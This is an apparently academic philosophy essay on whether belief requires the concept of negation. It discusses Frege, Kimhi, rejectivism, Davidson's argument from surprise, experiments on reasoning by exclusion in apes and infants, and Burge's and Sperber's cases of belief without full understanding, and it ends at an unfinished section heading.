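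For Frege, he argues, judging p and judging not-p are only weakly opposed. Imagine a teacher who holds up cards with complicated names of numbers on them. A pupil has to say "yes" if the number is positive and "no" if it is not. If she says both "yes" and "no" to a card that reads "(54/4) − 12", she has taken a stand against herself. If she says "yes" to that card and "yes" to another that reads "−((54/4) − 12)", she has only got her sums wrong. The minus sign is an operation on numbers and has nothing in itself to do with saying "yes" or "no". (The analogy is not perfect, because zero would earn a "no" on both cards, whereas p and not-p cannot both be false.)

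Frege separates the content of a judgment from the act of judging. Negation operates on thoughts, as the minus sign operates on numbers, and judging is something a thinker does with the resulting thoughts. A person who judges both p and not-p has made a mistake about how the two thoughts are related, but in judging that p she was not thereby rejecting the judgment that not-p.

Frege might answer that to judge p is to recognise that p is true, and that the truth of p is the falsity of not-p, so whoever judges p recognises that not-p is false. Johnston replies that this would only give another positive judgment, with not-not-p as its content, and not an act of rejecting not-p. *What is the Great Debt to Frege?* makes the related charge that Frege's idea of opposite thoughts conflicts with his treatment of negation as a truth-function.

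If Johnston is right, Frege has two options, and Premise 1 fails on both. He can accept a separate act of denial directed at p, the view Wittgenstein attributed to him. A thinker who judges that p then rules out denying p, and she has to grasp only p. Or he can stop treating judgment as a rejection of anything and rely on considerations of economy, as he does in "Negation".

Johnston thinks that Wittgenstein could keep what Frege had to give up, because the *Tractatus* does not separate content from judging. On Johnston's reading, a content is a way of judging, as a waltz is a way of dancing, rather than something that exists before the act, like a cake that someone eats. The truth of p is then the same thing as the correctness of judging p and the incorrectness of judging not-p, and the two judgments are as strongly opposed as winning and losing. Wittgenstein even said, in notes dictated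 to G. E. Moore, that p has no sense if not-p has none.

But a thinker may not know about an opposition of this kind. Jack might play Jill online believing he was playing a computer, and he could win without knowing that Jill existed, let alone that she had lost. Similarly, p may need not-p to have a sense, even though some people grasp p without grasping not-p. Ten would not be the number it is if eleven did not come after it, but a child who can count only to ten can understand that she has ten fingers.

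Johnston mentions one way a thinker might be aware of the opposition. If someone who judges that p takes her judgment to be correct, and its correctness is the incorrectness of the opposite judgment, then perhaps she takes the opposite judgment to be incorrect. This assumes she knows that the correctness of one is the incorrectness of the other. It also requires her to have the idea of a correct judgment. That requirement is close to the reflective reading of the negation requirement, and a small child would probably find the idea harder to grasp than the word "not".

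### Kimhi's two-way capacity

In *Thinking and Being* (2018), Kimhi builds the opposition into the ability to judge. Raysmith (2023), in *Showing, Not Saying, Negation and Falsehood*, introduces the view through a distinction of Aristotle's. Heat can only make things hot, but medical knowledge can produce opposite results, since the doctor who knows which dose will cure a patient also knows which will make him ill. Kimhi thinks that the ability to judge is a two-way capacity of this kind. Its two acts are judging that p and judging that not-p. (Health and disease are contraries, whereas Kimhi's pairs are a proposition and its negation.)

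Kimhi still has to explain how p can occur in "not-p" when nobody is asserting it. Frege explained this by separating a content from the act of asserting it, but Kimhi denies that the two are separate. He compares the unasserted p to a flight attendant's demonstration of a life jacket, which shows passengers the act of using it without her actually using it. Similarly, someone who judges that the cup is not full displays the judgment that it is full and disagrees with it instead of making it. The positive judgment comes first in one respect, because the negative one displays it. But Narboux (2021), in a review of *Thinking and Being*, explains that Kimhi also thinks "p" owes its sense to the pair of p and not-p, and to its ability to occur in larger contexts.

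If this is right, someone can judge that the cup is full only if she could use the same capacity to judge that it is not full, and only if she can use the proposition in more complex thoughts. That is very close to the operator reading, which neither Frege's essay nor the argument from content could support.

Kimhi's case for the view rests largely on the problems that arise when we separate content from judgment. The inference "A believes that it is raining; it is raining; so A's belief is correct" is obviously valid. But on Frege's theory, the words "it is raining" change their significance after "believes that", so the premises seem to have nothing in common. Narboux adds that it is unclear how a content could be true, or could show how things are, if it did not already say that they are so.

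These are real difficulties for Frege, but they do not show that a capacity to judge must have two acts. Content and assertion might be inseparable in a thinker who could only judge positively. Kimhi could reply that such a thinker can only affirm p, which is too little to count as judging. But a child who tips a cup to find out whether it is full seems to do more than that. She leaves the question open, looks, and only then makes up her mind. The comparison with medicine does not show that judging needs two acts either, because a father may know one safe dose of one syrup and have no idea how much would be dangerous. Aristotle could say that the father has no real medical knowledge, and Kimhi could say that the child does not really judge, but Kimhi would then need a reason other than her lack of negation.

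Narboux objects that some of Kimhi's own claims have no intelligible negation. Kimhi writes, for example, that negating a verb is *not* a different way of combining the terms of a sentence, and he regards the opposite view as confused, not merely false. But if the opposite view is unintelligible, his claim cannot be one of the two acts of a two-way capacity. If the claim nevertheless makes sense, his theory leaves out at least one use of "not", and if it makes no sense, he must explain what he was doing when he wrote it. The first possibility should worry a defender of the negation requirement, because people could then understand a claim that has no intelligible negation. She can avoid the problem by limiting the requirement to ordinary contingent matters, as she already had to do because of arithmetic.

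Raysmith tries to rescue Kimhi's account but first raises a further problem for it. Kimhi treats judging things red and judging them blue as unconnected capacities, so he cannot explain why a book fails to be red because it is blue rather than because it is rectangular. Raysmith's solution borrows Wittgenstein's later idea of a sample, such as the metal bar in Paris that once defined the metre. To judge that a rod is a metre long is to represent it as matching the bar in length, and to judge that it is not is to represent it as failing to match. Samples also come in families, so a book that matches the blue swatch normally cannot match the red one, but it can be any shape.

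This gives Raysmith an answer to Narboux. Someone who holds up a swatch and says "This is sepia" is introducing a sample and so laying down a rule, which is neither true nor false. Raysmith classes Kimhi's troublesome sentences with such rules, so they do not need negations.

The answer limits the theory to judgments that can be true or false, and Raysmith recommends his account of those judgments without claiming to prove it. It also makes Kimhi's capacity look less demanding. A child could use one full cup as a sample and sort other cups by whether they matched it. She would then be aware of both matches and failures to match, as the discrimination reading requires, but she might have no thought such as "this cup doesn't match" that she could put after an "if".

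### Rejection as the basis of negation

Frege explained denial in terms of negation, but some philosophers reverse the order and explain negation in terms of denial. Humberstone (2000), in *The revival of rejective negation*, calls this view rejectivism and associates its revival with Huw Price and Timothy Smiley. Rejectivists hold that people grasp the difference between assent and dissent before they understand "not". They then explain not-p by saying that assenting to it amounts to dissenting from p. Ian Rumfitt, who has developed logical systems based on assertion and rejection, similarly thinks that mastering a simple sentence involves learning what would entitle one to affirm it and what would entitle one to reject it.

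*Weak Rejection* describes Smiley's method for telling rejection from negation, in which one asks oneself a question and answers it. Answering "no" to "Is the cup full?" rejects the proposition that the cup is full, while answering "yes" to "Is the cup not full?" asserts its negation. Only the second question contains "not". Rejecting a proposition also differs from having no opinion about it. *A Paradox of Rejection* treats rejection as equal in strength to assertion and incompatible with suspending judgment. Adler's students did not believe that the number of atoms in the table was odd, but they had not rejected that proposition.

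Rejectivists can accept that Frege's inference about the cup shows there is more to "not" than answering "no", since nobody rejects anything in saying "If the cup is not full, someone has drunk from it". They can say that a person first learns to reject p and then learns a word that turns this act into something she can assert, suppose or put after an "if". Hewitt (2021), in *Negation, denial and falsity*, defends a version of this view, on which negation embeds the deniability of a proposition into contexts of assertion. Humberstone also thinks Frege's argument fails to refute rejectivism, although he has other doubts about rejectivism.

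Frege's argument even helps to show how someone could reject a proposition without having the concept of negation. If answering "no" to p is not enough to supply not-p for use in an inference, then being able to answer "no" may not require that concept.

Frank Ramsey described such a thinker in his half of the symposium *Facts and Propositions* (Ramsey and Moore, 1927). He confined himself to beliefs that people express in words or other symbols, and set aside the sense in which a chicken may believe that a caterpillar is poisonous. His thinker considers a simple sentence and comes to believe or disbelieve it. At first, belief and disbelief are just two different feelings towards the same sentence, and neither involves the word "not". She needs the word to tell other people about her disbelief. Through association, she then begins to use it in her private thinking, and sometimes believes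 "not-p" where she would once have disbelieved "p".

Ramsey called disbelieving p and believing not-p equivalent, and he thought the central difficulty of the subject was to say what this meant. He answered that they share many of their causes and effects. For example, if a cup feels light, a thirsty person may disbelieve that it is full or believe that it is not full, and either way she will probably fetch the jug. Ramsey concluded that the two states express a single attitude, though he wished he could define the relevant causes and effects more precisely.

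This seems to imply that anyone who rejects p believes not-p, even if she has no word for "not". But disbelieving p and believing not-p can share many causes and effects without sharing all of them. Suppose two people hear that if the cup is not full, someone has drunk from it. One believes that the cup is not full, so she can conclude that someone has drunk from it. The other merely disbelieves that it is full, so she has no belief that matches the "if" clause, and if she lacks negation she will not have understood the conditional. She could acquire a habit of coming to believe that someone has drunk from the cup whenever she rejects "The cup is full". But she would need a separate habit for every such conclusion, and none of them would let her work out what follows from the cup's not being full while she was still undecided about whether it was. Ramsey introduced the equivalence only after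 his thinker had acquired "not", so his account leaves room for an earlier stage at which she could disbelieve p but not yet believe not-p.

### Saying "no" without thinking "not"

Suppose the child who has "full" and "empty" but no general "not" believes that the cup on the table is full, then picks it up and finds it lighter than she expected. If she now believes that it is empty, she has exchanged one belief for a contrary one, and we need not credit her with rejecting anything. Pushing the cup away would not show rejection either, since she might simply not want a drink. But if she shakes her head when someone says "Full?" and then looks inside to see how much there is, she is not treating the cup as empty. She would also be more surprised to find it full than half full, so she has not merely suspended judgment.

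It is most natural to say that this child has rejected the proposition that the cup is full without settling on an alternative. She cannot wonder whether it is not full, suppose that it is not, or reject the suggestion that it is not. The bilateral systems have a similar limit, because their signs for "yes" and "no" apply only to whole sentences, and each sentence can take only one sign. A thinker could therefore reject p without being able to think not-p on the operator reading, but not on the discrimination reading, at least if she rejects p for good reasons, since she must then be able to tell cases where p is true, such as full cups, from the rest.

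The argument from judging relies on the claim that nobody can answer a question "yes" unless she could also have answered "no". This may be true, since a creature that affirmed whatever came into its head would hardly be judging. But both answers concern the same proposition, so the ability to judge that p requires at most the ability to reject p. This leaves open whether infants and other animals have beliefs without being able to think the corresponding negations.

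## Belief in thinkers who may lack negation

Dogs and one-year-olds seem to have beliefs but show little sign of understanding negation, so they look like counterexamples to the negation requirement. Donald Davidson would have denied that they have beliefs. He held that having a belief requires understanding that beliefs can be mistaken, and he thought that only creatures with language understand this.

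### Surprise and the possibility of error

Davidson argued for this in "Thought and Talk" (1975), which Marcelo Fischborn translated into Portuguese as *Pensamento e fala* (Davidson 2013). Suppose we are trying to interpret speakers of an unknown language. We can observe which sentences they hold true and when, and a good theory of what they mean will make most of those sentences true, but not all, because people get things wrong. Davidson thought that we need the idea of belief for exactly these cases, where someone holds a false sentence true, and that we could not acquire it in any other way. He added that a believer must understand that she could be mistaken, which means grasping the contrast between true and false belief.

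Davidson, in *Rational Animals* (1982), defends that last claim with an example. He believes that there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket, finds no coin and is surprised. The argument he builds on this has five steps:

1. Nobody can have enough beliefs to have any at all without being liable to surprise.
2. To be surprised is, among other things, to come to believe that one's earlier belief was false.
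3. That is a belief about a belief, so it requires the concept of belief.
4. A belief is a state that can be true or false, so whoever has the concept of belief grasps the contrast between what someone believes and what is the case.
5. So whoever has beliefs grasps that contrast.

Davidson adds that only communication in language could give a creature the contrast. He admits that he doesn't know how to show this, and offers an analogy. Someone bolted to the ground could tell the direction of a distant object but not how far away it was. To locate it, she would need a second vantage point, which Davidson thinks another speaker supplies.

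The first five steps matter more here. If they are sound, the independence claim is false on the reflective reading, because nobody believes that the cup is full without having the idea that a belief may be false. It is then probably false on the operator reading too, because someone who can think "my belief that there is a coin in my pocket is false" can use this thought in most of the ways they would use "there is no coin in my pocket". It is less clear that someone who can think negations can also think that a belief is false. In an example from *awareness of belief*, Tom thinks that it isn't raining and is aware that Molly thinks it is. One of the two beliefs must be false, so Tom is aware of a false belief, but it does not obviously follow that he can understand that one of them is false.

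The weak point is the combination of steps 1 and 2. Davidson distinguishes being surprised from being startled, and he says that to be surprised, one must not only stop believing that there is a coin but also notice the contrast between the earlier state and the later one. That may well be what "surprise" means, but then it is no longer obvious that every believer can be surprised. A creature might give up a belief, feel a jolt and look again without thinking about that belief.

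The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* reports the philosopher Peter Carruthers's account of how a creature could be surprised without having a belief about a belief. A mechanism in the creature's head takes in two contents, that there is a coin in the pocket and that there is no coin in the pocket. It responds to the conflict between them by widening the eyes, raising alertness and directing attention to the pocket. Surprise is the creature's awareness of these changes. No belief about a belief is needed because the mechanism responds to what the creature believes, not to the fact that the creature believes it.

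One of the two contents still contains a negation. This is no objection to Carruthers, who wanted to eliminate beliefs about beliefs, not negation. But the mechanism would work equally well if that content were replaced with "the pocket is empty", which is a contrary of "there is a coin in the pocket". Even without negation, a thinker with a few pairs of contraries could therefore be surprised in Carruthers's sense and correct her beliefs accordingly.

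Davidson discusses a hard case for his view, taken from Donald Weiss. Arthur is a dog-like creature from another planet who hatches on Earth and grows up alone and without language, while people watch him through one-way mirrors. One day he heats a piece of unfamiliar metal and cannot hammer it out. He paces, sits motionless for a quarter of an hour, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson agrees with Weiss that the essential question is whether we can describe Arthur as surprised, and that if he is surprised, he has reflective thoughts. On Davidson's theory, Arthur can't be surprised, because he has never communicated with anybody. Yet he seems to have discovered that the metal stayed hard and worked out what to change. It is hard to say what this would lack if he had never had an opinion about his own earlier opinion.

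### What a concept of belief might be

Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), argues that Davidson's case depends on an ambiguity in "concept of belief". Davidson needs it to be true both that believers must have a concept of belief and that having one requires language. Roskies thinks that each claim is plausible in some sense of the phrase, but that no single sense makes both true.

In the most demanding sense, having the concept of belief means being able to attribute false beliefs to other people. On the usual view, children pass the tests for this, called false-belief tasks, at about four, long after they begin to say things like "I think the ball is under the bed". If so, Davidson's argument fails because believers do not need the demanding concept. If Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon are right to see signs of the concept in infants who can barely talk, the argument fails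 because the concept does not require language.

In the least demanding sense, having the concept only requires appreciating that things can differ from how one takes them to be. Here Roskies relies on Karen Wynn's experiments with five-month-olds. An infant sees one toy and then a second go behind a screen. When the screen drops, infants look longer if there is only one toy than if there are two. Monkeys also look longer at outcomes that violate their expectations, so the effect does not seem to require even an undeveloped capacity for language.

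Davidson could answer that these infants are startled rather than surprised. Roskies thinks there must be some sense in which the infant registers the mismatch and trusts her eyes over her expectation, and that doing so is essentially recognising that beliefs can fail to match the world. This is too quick, because a child who trusts her eyes may only be replacing one belief with another, much as a thermostat can be designed to favour a new reading over an old one. But if the looking times show no more than this, Davidson needs another reason to think that believers must do more than replace beliefs, and the argument from surprise was supposed to provide it.

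Roskies also considers an intermediate sense, the ability to attribute mental states to oneself or others without passing a false-belief task. Low-ranking chimpanzees, for example, will approach food near a dominant male only if he cannot see it. (Roskies calls them rhesus monkeys, but the study she cites was of chimpanzees.) She concedes that the evidence for anything like attributions of *belief* is weaker, and that these might require language. But she sees no argument that a creature must be able to attribute beliefs to have beliefs of its own. One would expect attributing beliefs to depend on having them, since a belief about one's beliefs is itself a belief. A creature may well need the concept of belief to recognise that it has beliefs, but recognising them goes beyond having them.

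The ambiguity also affects what the argument could show about negation. If having a concept of belief only means being able to revise one's picture of the cup when the evidence goes against it, all believers may have one, but the argument then supports at most the discrimination reading. If the concept includes the idea of a false belief, Davidson would have a basis for the reflective reading, but he would have to deny that many children who can talk have beliefs.

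Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, thinks that Davidson's readers are wrong to take him as denying that creatures without language think, and that he held only that we could never confirm that they do. Some passages in "Rational Animals" are hard to reconcile with this reading. Davidson compares people who explain an animal's behaviour by its beliefs to an observer who explains a heat-seeking missile's flight by its desire to destroy an aeroplane. The observer may be justified, if he knows no better, but he is wrong. Davidson also says that if language is necessary for thought, we can go on explaining the behaviour of speechless animals in this way while recognising that they have no beliefs.

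Couto's arguments nevertheless support little more than his weaker conclusion, that nobody could confirm that the dog has beliefs. This is of little use to a defender of the negation requirement, who has to say that the dog has no beliefs. The dog could have beliefs that nobody can confirm, and it would then be a counterexample.

### Does one thought bring others with it?

"Rational Animals" contains another possible argument that belief requires a grasp of negation, one that does not depend on surprise. Davidson starts with Norman Malcolm's story of a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog misses the swerve and barks up the oak. Malcolm said that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson asks whether a dog can think of anything as a tree unless it also believes that trees grow, need water and can burn. He held that a thought gets its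 identity from its place in a network of logically related thoughts, so anyone with a single belief must have "a largely correct logic".

The objection to ascribing beliefs to the dog has drawn many replies. Starzak and Newen reduce it to two premises and reject both. The first is that we may ascribe beliefs to animals only if we may ascribe specific ones, and the second is that we may not ascribe specific ones. Fodor and Ernest Lepore object that no two people share all their background beliefs about anything, so a strict version of the theory would imply that no two people have beliefs about the same thing.

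But even if Davidson is right about the network, it need not contain any negations. He explains that having a largely correct logic means having a pattern of beliefs that cohere logically, and beliefs can cohere without any of them being negative. For example, a child who stops believing that the cup is full as soon as she believes that it is empty has a coherent pattern of beliefs about cups.

Gareth Evans's Generality Constraint may be a better reason to expect negation. Roughly, someone who can think that *a* is *F* must be able to think that *a* is *G*, for every property *G* that she has an idea of, and that *b* is *F*, for every object *b* that she can think about. Someone who thinks that the cup is full uses two abilities, one for thinking of the cup and one for thinking of things as full, and she can use each in other thoughts. This suggests that she understands "full" as a condition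 that some things meet and others do not.

That gives some support to the discrimination reading. The operator reading would also require counting *not being full* among the properties she has an idea of, and the constraint does not tell us to do that. Suppose a child can think of a cup, a bottle and a bath, and has ideas of being full, empty, wet and dry. By the constraint, she can think all twelve combinations, and none of them is a negation. If she acquires "not" and can apply it once to each, she can think another twelve. The constraint only combines ideas a thinker already has, so it fits the conditional reading and does not support anything stronger.

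Some philosophers doubt that animals satisfy the constraint. Under the constraint, if Malcolm's dog can think that it is chasing a cat, it must also be able to think that a cat is chasing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Elisabeth Camp's argument that few animals have thoughts structured in this way. Carruthers and others dispute this. Someone who accepts Camp's argument can conclude either that dogs do not have beliefs or that some beliefs are less systematic than ours.

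Fodor gives even less reason to expect a thinker to have negation. On his view, to have the concept of a cup is to have a mental symbol that stands in the right causal relation to cups, whatever else one can think or infer. It is therefore possible in principle to have the concepts of a cup and of being full without having the concept of negation. Fodor did think that thought is systematic, but he explained this by supposing that we think in an inner language whose symbols recombine, and he did not suppose that such a language must have a symbol for "not".

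A language without one need not be primitive. Take one that has simple sentences and "and", "or" and "if … then", and suppose that all its simple sentences are true. Then every sentence one can build from them is true as well, since none of these words ever makes a falsehood out of truths. The negation of a simple sentence would have to be false in that case, so no sentence in the language can express it, however long. Somebody who thought in this language could follow chains of conditional reasoning and satisfy the Generality Constraint, but she could not think that the cup is not full. (She could if the language had a sentence that is false whatever happens, because "if the cup is full, then" followed by such a sentence is true exactly when the cup is not full.)

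Fodor's theory is less convincing for "not" itself, because the symbol has nothing in the world to be causally related to. Perhaps a thinker must be able to make certain inferences with the concept of negation in order to have it. But it would not follow that she needs the concept of negation to have any other concept.

### Maps and pictures

Camp has also argued that a creature might think with something more like a map than a sentence. Malcolm's dog would then have a map of the garden with a mark for the cat at the oak. If the dog uses the map to decide where to bark, and moves the mark when it sees the cat elsewhere, the map does much of what we expect a belief to do. The map can also be wrong, as it is when the cat is in the maple.

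Maps have no obvious way of negating. The simplest way would be to leave a blank, but a blank at the maple might mean either that there is no cat there or that nobody has looked. Michael Rescorla emphasises that we normally read a blank as absence, so that where no church is marked, there is no church. A map read this way rules out a great deal without any sign for "not". The dog's map places the cat at the oak and so rules out the maple. But the dog cannot represent that the cat is not at the oak while leaving open where it is.

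A mapmaker could get round this by drawing a crossed-out cat at the oak and reading all blanks as "unknown". Crossing out can negate a single mark, but not a whole map. Suppose a garden has three trees, each with or without a cat, which makes eight possible arrangements. A map that marks all three trees fits one arrangement, and its negation is true in the other seven. A map that marks two trees fits two arrangements, a map that marks one fits four, and a blank map fits all eight, so no map fits exactly seven. To represent that at least one of the marks is wrong, the dog would need several maps and some way of treating them as alternatives, or something that works like a sentence.

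Pictures have the same limitation. Someone can use Wittgenstein's drawing of the fencers to deny something, but nothing in the drawing expresses the negation.

The example of a dog that thinks with maps shows that we can make sense of a creature that represents how things are, gets them wrong and corrects itself without a negation operator. Nobody has shown that dogs do think this way. Still, a defender of the operator reading has to explain why such a creature would not believe anything.

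### Two cups and four cups

Several experiments seem to show animals and infants reasoning with "not". Josep Call hid food in one of two cups and showed great apes that the other was empty, either by letting them look inside or by shaking it to show that nothing rattled. The apes, as a group, then tended to choose the cup with the food, although they had neither seen nor heard the food. They might have reasoned that the food was in A or B, that it was not in A, and so that it was in B, which logicians call a disjunctive syllogism.

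They might also just have avoided a cup they knew was empty, which would leave only one to choose. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* (2024) describes a less obvious explanation that Brian Leahy and Susan Carey proposed. On their "minimal model", animals and infants do not consider alternative possibilities. An ape that doesn't know where the food is imagines it in one place and from then on treats that guess as a fact.

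Shilpa Mody and Carey designed a harder task to separate these explanations. They used four cups in two pairs and hid a sticker in each pair, out of the child's sight. An experimenter then showed that one cup was empty. The other cup in that pair must contain a sticker, while each cup in the remaining pair has only an even chance of containing one. The three explanations agree about two cups but not about four:

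| What the chooser does | Chance of picking the right cup out of two | Chance of picking the certain cup out of four |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids the empty cup and otherwise picks at random | 100% | 33% |
| Makes one guess per sticker and treats it as known | 100% | 50% |
| Works out which cup must contain a sticker | 100% | 100% |

The child takes one sticker to be in the only cup left in its pair, and guesses which cup of the second pair holds the other. She then thinks she knows where both stickers are, so she has no reason to prefer the cup that is really certain. This produces the 50 per cent in the second row.

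Mody and Carey found that children of three to five succeeded at the four-cup task and that children of two and a half did not. In a similar task with three cups, one cup certainly contains a reward and a second reward is in one of the other two. Animals and young children do badly at this task. The 2024 chimpanzee paper reports that they choose the certain cup about as often as an alternative with a 50 per cent chance, as the minimal model predicts. But the paper also describes an experiment in which chimpanzees had to find a single piece of food in one of two containers. They acted to keep access to both unless they had seen where the food went. An animal that had taken its guess for a fact would have had no reason to do so. The paper's conclusion, given in its title, is that chimpanzees recognise that their guesses could be wrong and can pass a two-cup task. Apes' abilities here remain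 in dispute, and Jones and Call (2025), in *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task*, describe the role of such inferences in other species as a matter of intense debate.

To keep both containers within reach, a chimpanzee only has to treat the food as possibly in one and possibly in the other. It need not think of either possibility as a guess, or of a guess as something that can be false. The phrase "recognise that their guesses could be wrong" sounds like the reflective reading, but the behaviour doesn't require that much.

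### Present and absent

Even perfect performance with four cups would not show that the chooser had the concept of negation. José Luis Bermúdez thinks that animals cannot have it, because he believes that negation requires thinking about thoughts, which is possible only with sentences of a public language. To explain why animals seem to reason by exclusion, he suggests that they use pairs of contraries, such as present and absent. An ape can think that food is present in a cup or that it is absent from it. If the ape also expects the food to be in one cup whenever it is absent from the other, it will choose correctly. With four cups, the same expectation about each pair is enough. The four-cup task therefore tests whether children appreciate that the food is certain to be in one place and only possibly in others, and is a weak test of whether they have the concept of negation.

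The alternative explanation doesn't depend on Bermúdez's claim about public language, which may be wrong. Like "even" and "odd", "present" and "absent" leave no middle case, at least for a single item and a single cup. So an experiment that only tests reasoning about whether food is in a cup can't distinguish a thinker with the contrary from one with the negation. We would have to find out whether the thinker can reason the same way about colours, people and weather, or can leave the alternatives open when there are more than two.

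Experiments with infants come closer, because they concern what an object is and not just where it is. Nicolò Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues showed infants of twelve and nineteen months animations of two objects whose top parts looked the same. Behind a screen, a cup scooped up one object, leaving only the object's top visible. Once the infants saw which object had stayed behind, they could work out which was in the cup, and they looked longer if the cup turned out to contain the wrong one.

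Leahy and Carey reply that infants might be guessing one thing at a time, and *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world* responds by calculating how often such guesses would be right. An infant who guesses at random between two objects is right half the time. The other half of the time, she sees that her guess doesn't fit and guesses again at random, which makes her right in another quarter of cases, or 75 per cent in all. In one of the paper's experiments, infants had to identify hidden objects by elimination to learn which object a person reaching for them preferred. To an infant who was guessing, the person would have seemed to choose the other object on a quarter of the trials, and earlier research had found that infants do not attribute a preference to someone that inconsistent. Since the infants did attribute a preference, they were probably not guessing in this way.

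The calculation assumes that an infant who has just found her guess to be wrong is as likely as before to repeat it. If she instead switches to the other object, she will be right every time. She would then be ruling something out, but this could be rejection, which a thinker may be capable of before she has any negated thought to use in a conditional. The result counts against blind guessing but leaves open whether infants have a negation operator.

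Roman Feiman and colleagues hid a ball in a bucket or a truck and found that toddlers were as late to succeed with the clue "no", given in answer to a question, as with clues such as "It's not in the bucket". Learning the word "not" therefore does not seem to fully explain the delay. The children had already been saying "no" for many months, mostly to refuse things, but they may still have needed time to discover that it also expresses negation.

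Cesana-Arlotti and Halberda (2024), in *A Continuity in Logical Development*, come closest to testing for generality. They studied 36 toddlers between 2.3 and 3.2 years old, who had to learn a new word, learn a fact about a person and find the winner of a race. In all three tasks, the toddlers considered the alternatives and rejected the competitors before settling on an answer. It seems unlikely that they relied on a separate pair of contraries for each task, and a general ability to rule things out is a simpler explanation. But most children of this age already understand "not", so the study cannot show whether anyone reasons this way without understanding it.

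None of these experiments identifies a thinker who certainly lacks negation. Subjects who fail with three or four cups may have trouble with possibilities, and those who fail to follow "not" may have trouble with the word. But the experiments do show how much infants and apes can achieve with contraries and a willingness to revise, and this is a problem for the operator reading. If an ape expects food in a cup, looks there, finds the cup empty and turns to the other one, we have good reason to say that it believed the food was in the first cup, even if we don't know whether it thinks "not present" or "absent". A defender of the operator reading needs to know which it thinks. If the answer is "absent", she must withdraw the attribution or say that the ape has the belief without understanding it.

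The reflective reading is harder to defend, because it excludes many children who talk fluently about what they think, and Davidson's argument from surprise gives too little reason to accept that. The cases do not count against the discrimination reading. If an ape could not tell a cup with food in it from a cup without, we would have no grounds for crediting it with a belief about which cup held the food. The cases do not count against the conditional reading either, since it applies only to creatures that have a concept of negation.

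## Belief that comes apart from understanding

Someone who doubts that an ape can think "there is no food in the cup" can still say that it believes there is food there, if she accepts that it believes something it does not understand. She would then have to give up the understanding requirement, the claim that whoever believes p understands p. In June 2012, a month after the exchange about Heck's argument, another visitor to AskPhilosophers asked whether anyone can believe a proposition without understanding it, and Maitzen took up the question. The visitor added that total understanding is probably out of reach. If so, the plausibility of the requirement depends heavily on how much understanding is needed for belief.

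### Arthritis in the thigh

A man has had arthritis in his ankles for years and believes many true things about it, for example that it stiffens the joints. He tells his doctor that he now has it in his thigh too. The doctor replies that arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' account of *Foundations of Mind*, a volume of Tyler Burge's essays, the man "relinquishes his view" and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

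Burge introduced the case in "Individualism and the Mental" (1979). He thought that before the visit the man believed he had arthritis in his thigh, although he did not fully understand what arthritis was. The man accepts the doctor's correction because he thinks they have been talking about the same disease. If he had instead been using a concept of his own, covering pains in both joints and thighs, his belief may well have been true, and nothing the doctor said would have contradicted it. He ought then to have complained that the doctor had misunderstood him.

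Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and history, in a community where people also use "arthritis" for some ailments outside the joints. In a passage quoted in an MIT course handout, Burge says that this man lacks some, and probably all, of the beliefs we normally report with the word "arthritis". So what a person believes depends partly on how other people use the words he borrows from them. Philosophers call this deference. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, few philosophers denied Burge's general thesis by the early twenty-first century. McKinsey disagrees in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'* and thinks the argument comes nowhere near showing what its supporters and critics have taken it to show. Other critics doubt that the man's mistake is about the concept. If he has only made a factual mistake about a disease, he may have understood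 the word perfectly well.

On Burge's view, the man believes p but only partly understands it. He knows that arthritis is a disease, that it hurts and that doctors know more about it than he does. If Burge is right, belief doesn't require full understanding, though it may still require partial understanding.

The patient understands not-p exactly as well as he understands p. After the correction he believes that he does not have arthritis in his thigh, and he did not have to learn what "not" means to believe it. But partial understanding does affect the proof that the three claims conflict. If believers need only partly understand what they believe, the proof is incomplete unless the negation requirement covers partial understanding too. The argument from content does not show that it does, because the patient would misjudge whether p is true or false in some cases. We could add the claim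 that whoever partly understands p partly understands not-p. This is plausible for the patient, who has the word "not" and everything else he needs, but his case gives no reason to think it holds for a creature without negation.

### Suns and the Trinity

Partial understanding can be much weaker than the patient's. Sperber (1997), in *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs*, argues that people hold half-understood beliefs in a different way from ordinary ones. Any creature that adjusts its behaviour to its surroundings needs a store of representations that it treats as facts. For instance, a mouse runs when it adds "a cat is approaching" to its store. Sperber calls the representations in the human store *intuitive beliefs* and identifies them by our free use of them as premises. A *reflective belief* is embedded in another belief that supports it, such as "the teacher says that …" or "it is a scientific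 fact that …". The outer belief is in the store, though the inner one may not be there separately.

In Sperber's first example, a science teacher tells a girl called Lisa that there are millions of suns in the universe. Lisa had thought "Sun" was the name of a single thing. Sperber credits her with three intuitive beliefs: that her trustworthy teacher said this, that there are millions of Sun-like things, and that there are millions of "suns", whatever the teacher means by the word. She cannot yet have the intuitive belief that there are millions of suns, because she lacks the concept of a sun. She will still say that there are millions of suns and draw some conclusions from it, so by everyday standards she believes it.

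Bob, the second example, hears at Sunday school that the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one. He knows every word in the sentence but has only the vaguest idea of what it means as a whole. Sperber thinks that Bob believes it too, reflectively. He argues that if this doesn't count as belief, neither does much of what anthropologists and historians of ideas study. François Recanati, whose paper "Can we believe what we do not understand?" appears in the same journal issue, considered calling such states "quasi-beliefs", though Sperber reports that he then dismissed the notion.

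Lisa's case is close to that of Burge's patient. She partly understands p, and her teacher's usage can settle the rest, so it is reasonable to say that she believes p. Bob's case is harder because, although he certainly believes that a particular sentence is true, whether he also believes a definite proposition depends on whether someone he can defer to has one in mind. Many believers say that the doctrine is beyond human understanding. In a later piece for Cognition and Culture, *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing*, Sperber says that when the content is this obscure, it is unclear whether accepting it or rejecting it would be incoherent.

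Bob is also the reverse of the child with the cups, who can tell full cups from the rest without having the word "not". He can put "not" into his sentence, and can even reason that if the three are not one, his teacher is wrong. But he has no idea how things would differ if they were not one. So being able to use "not" doesn't help someone who doesn't understand the sentence he is negating.

### What happened to McKinley

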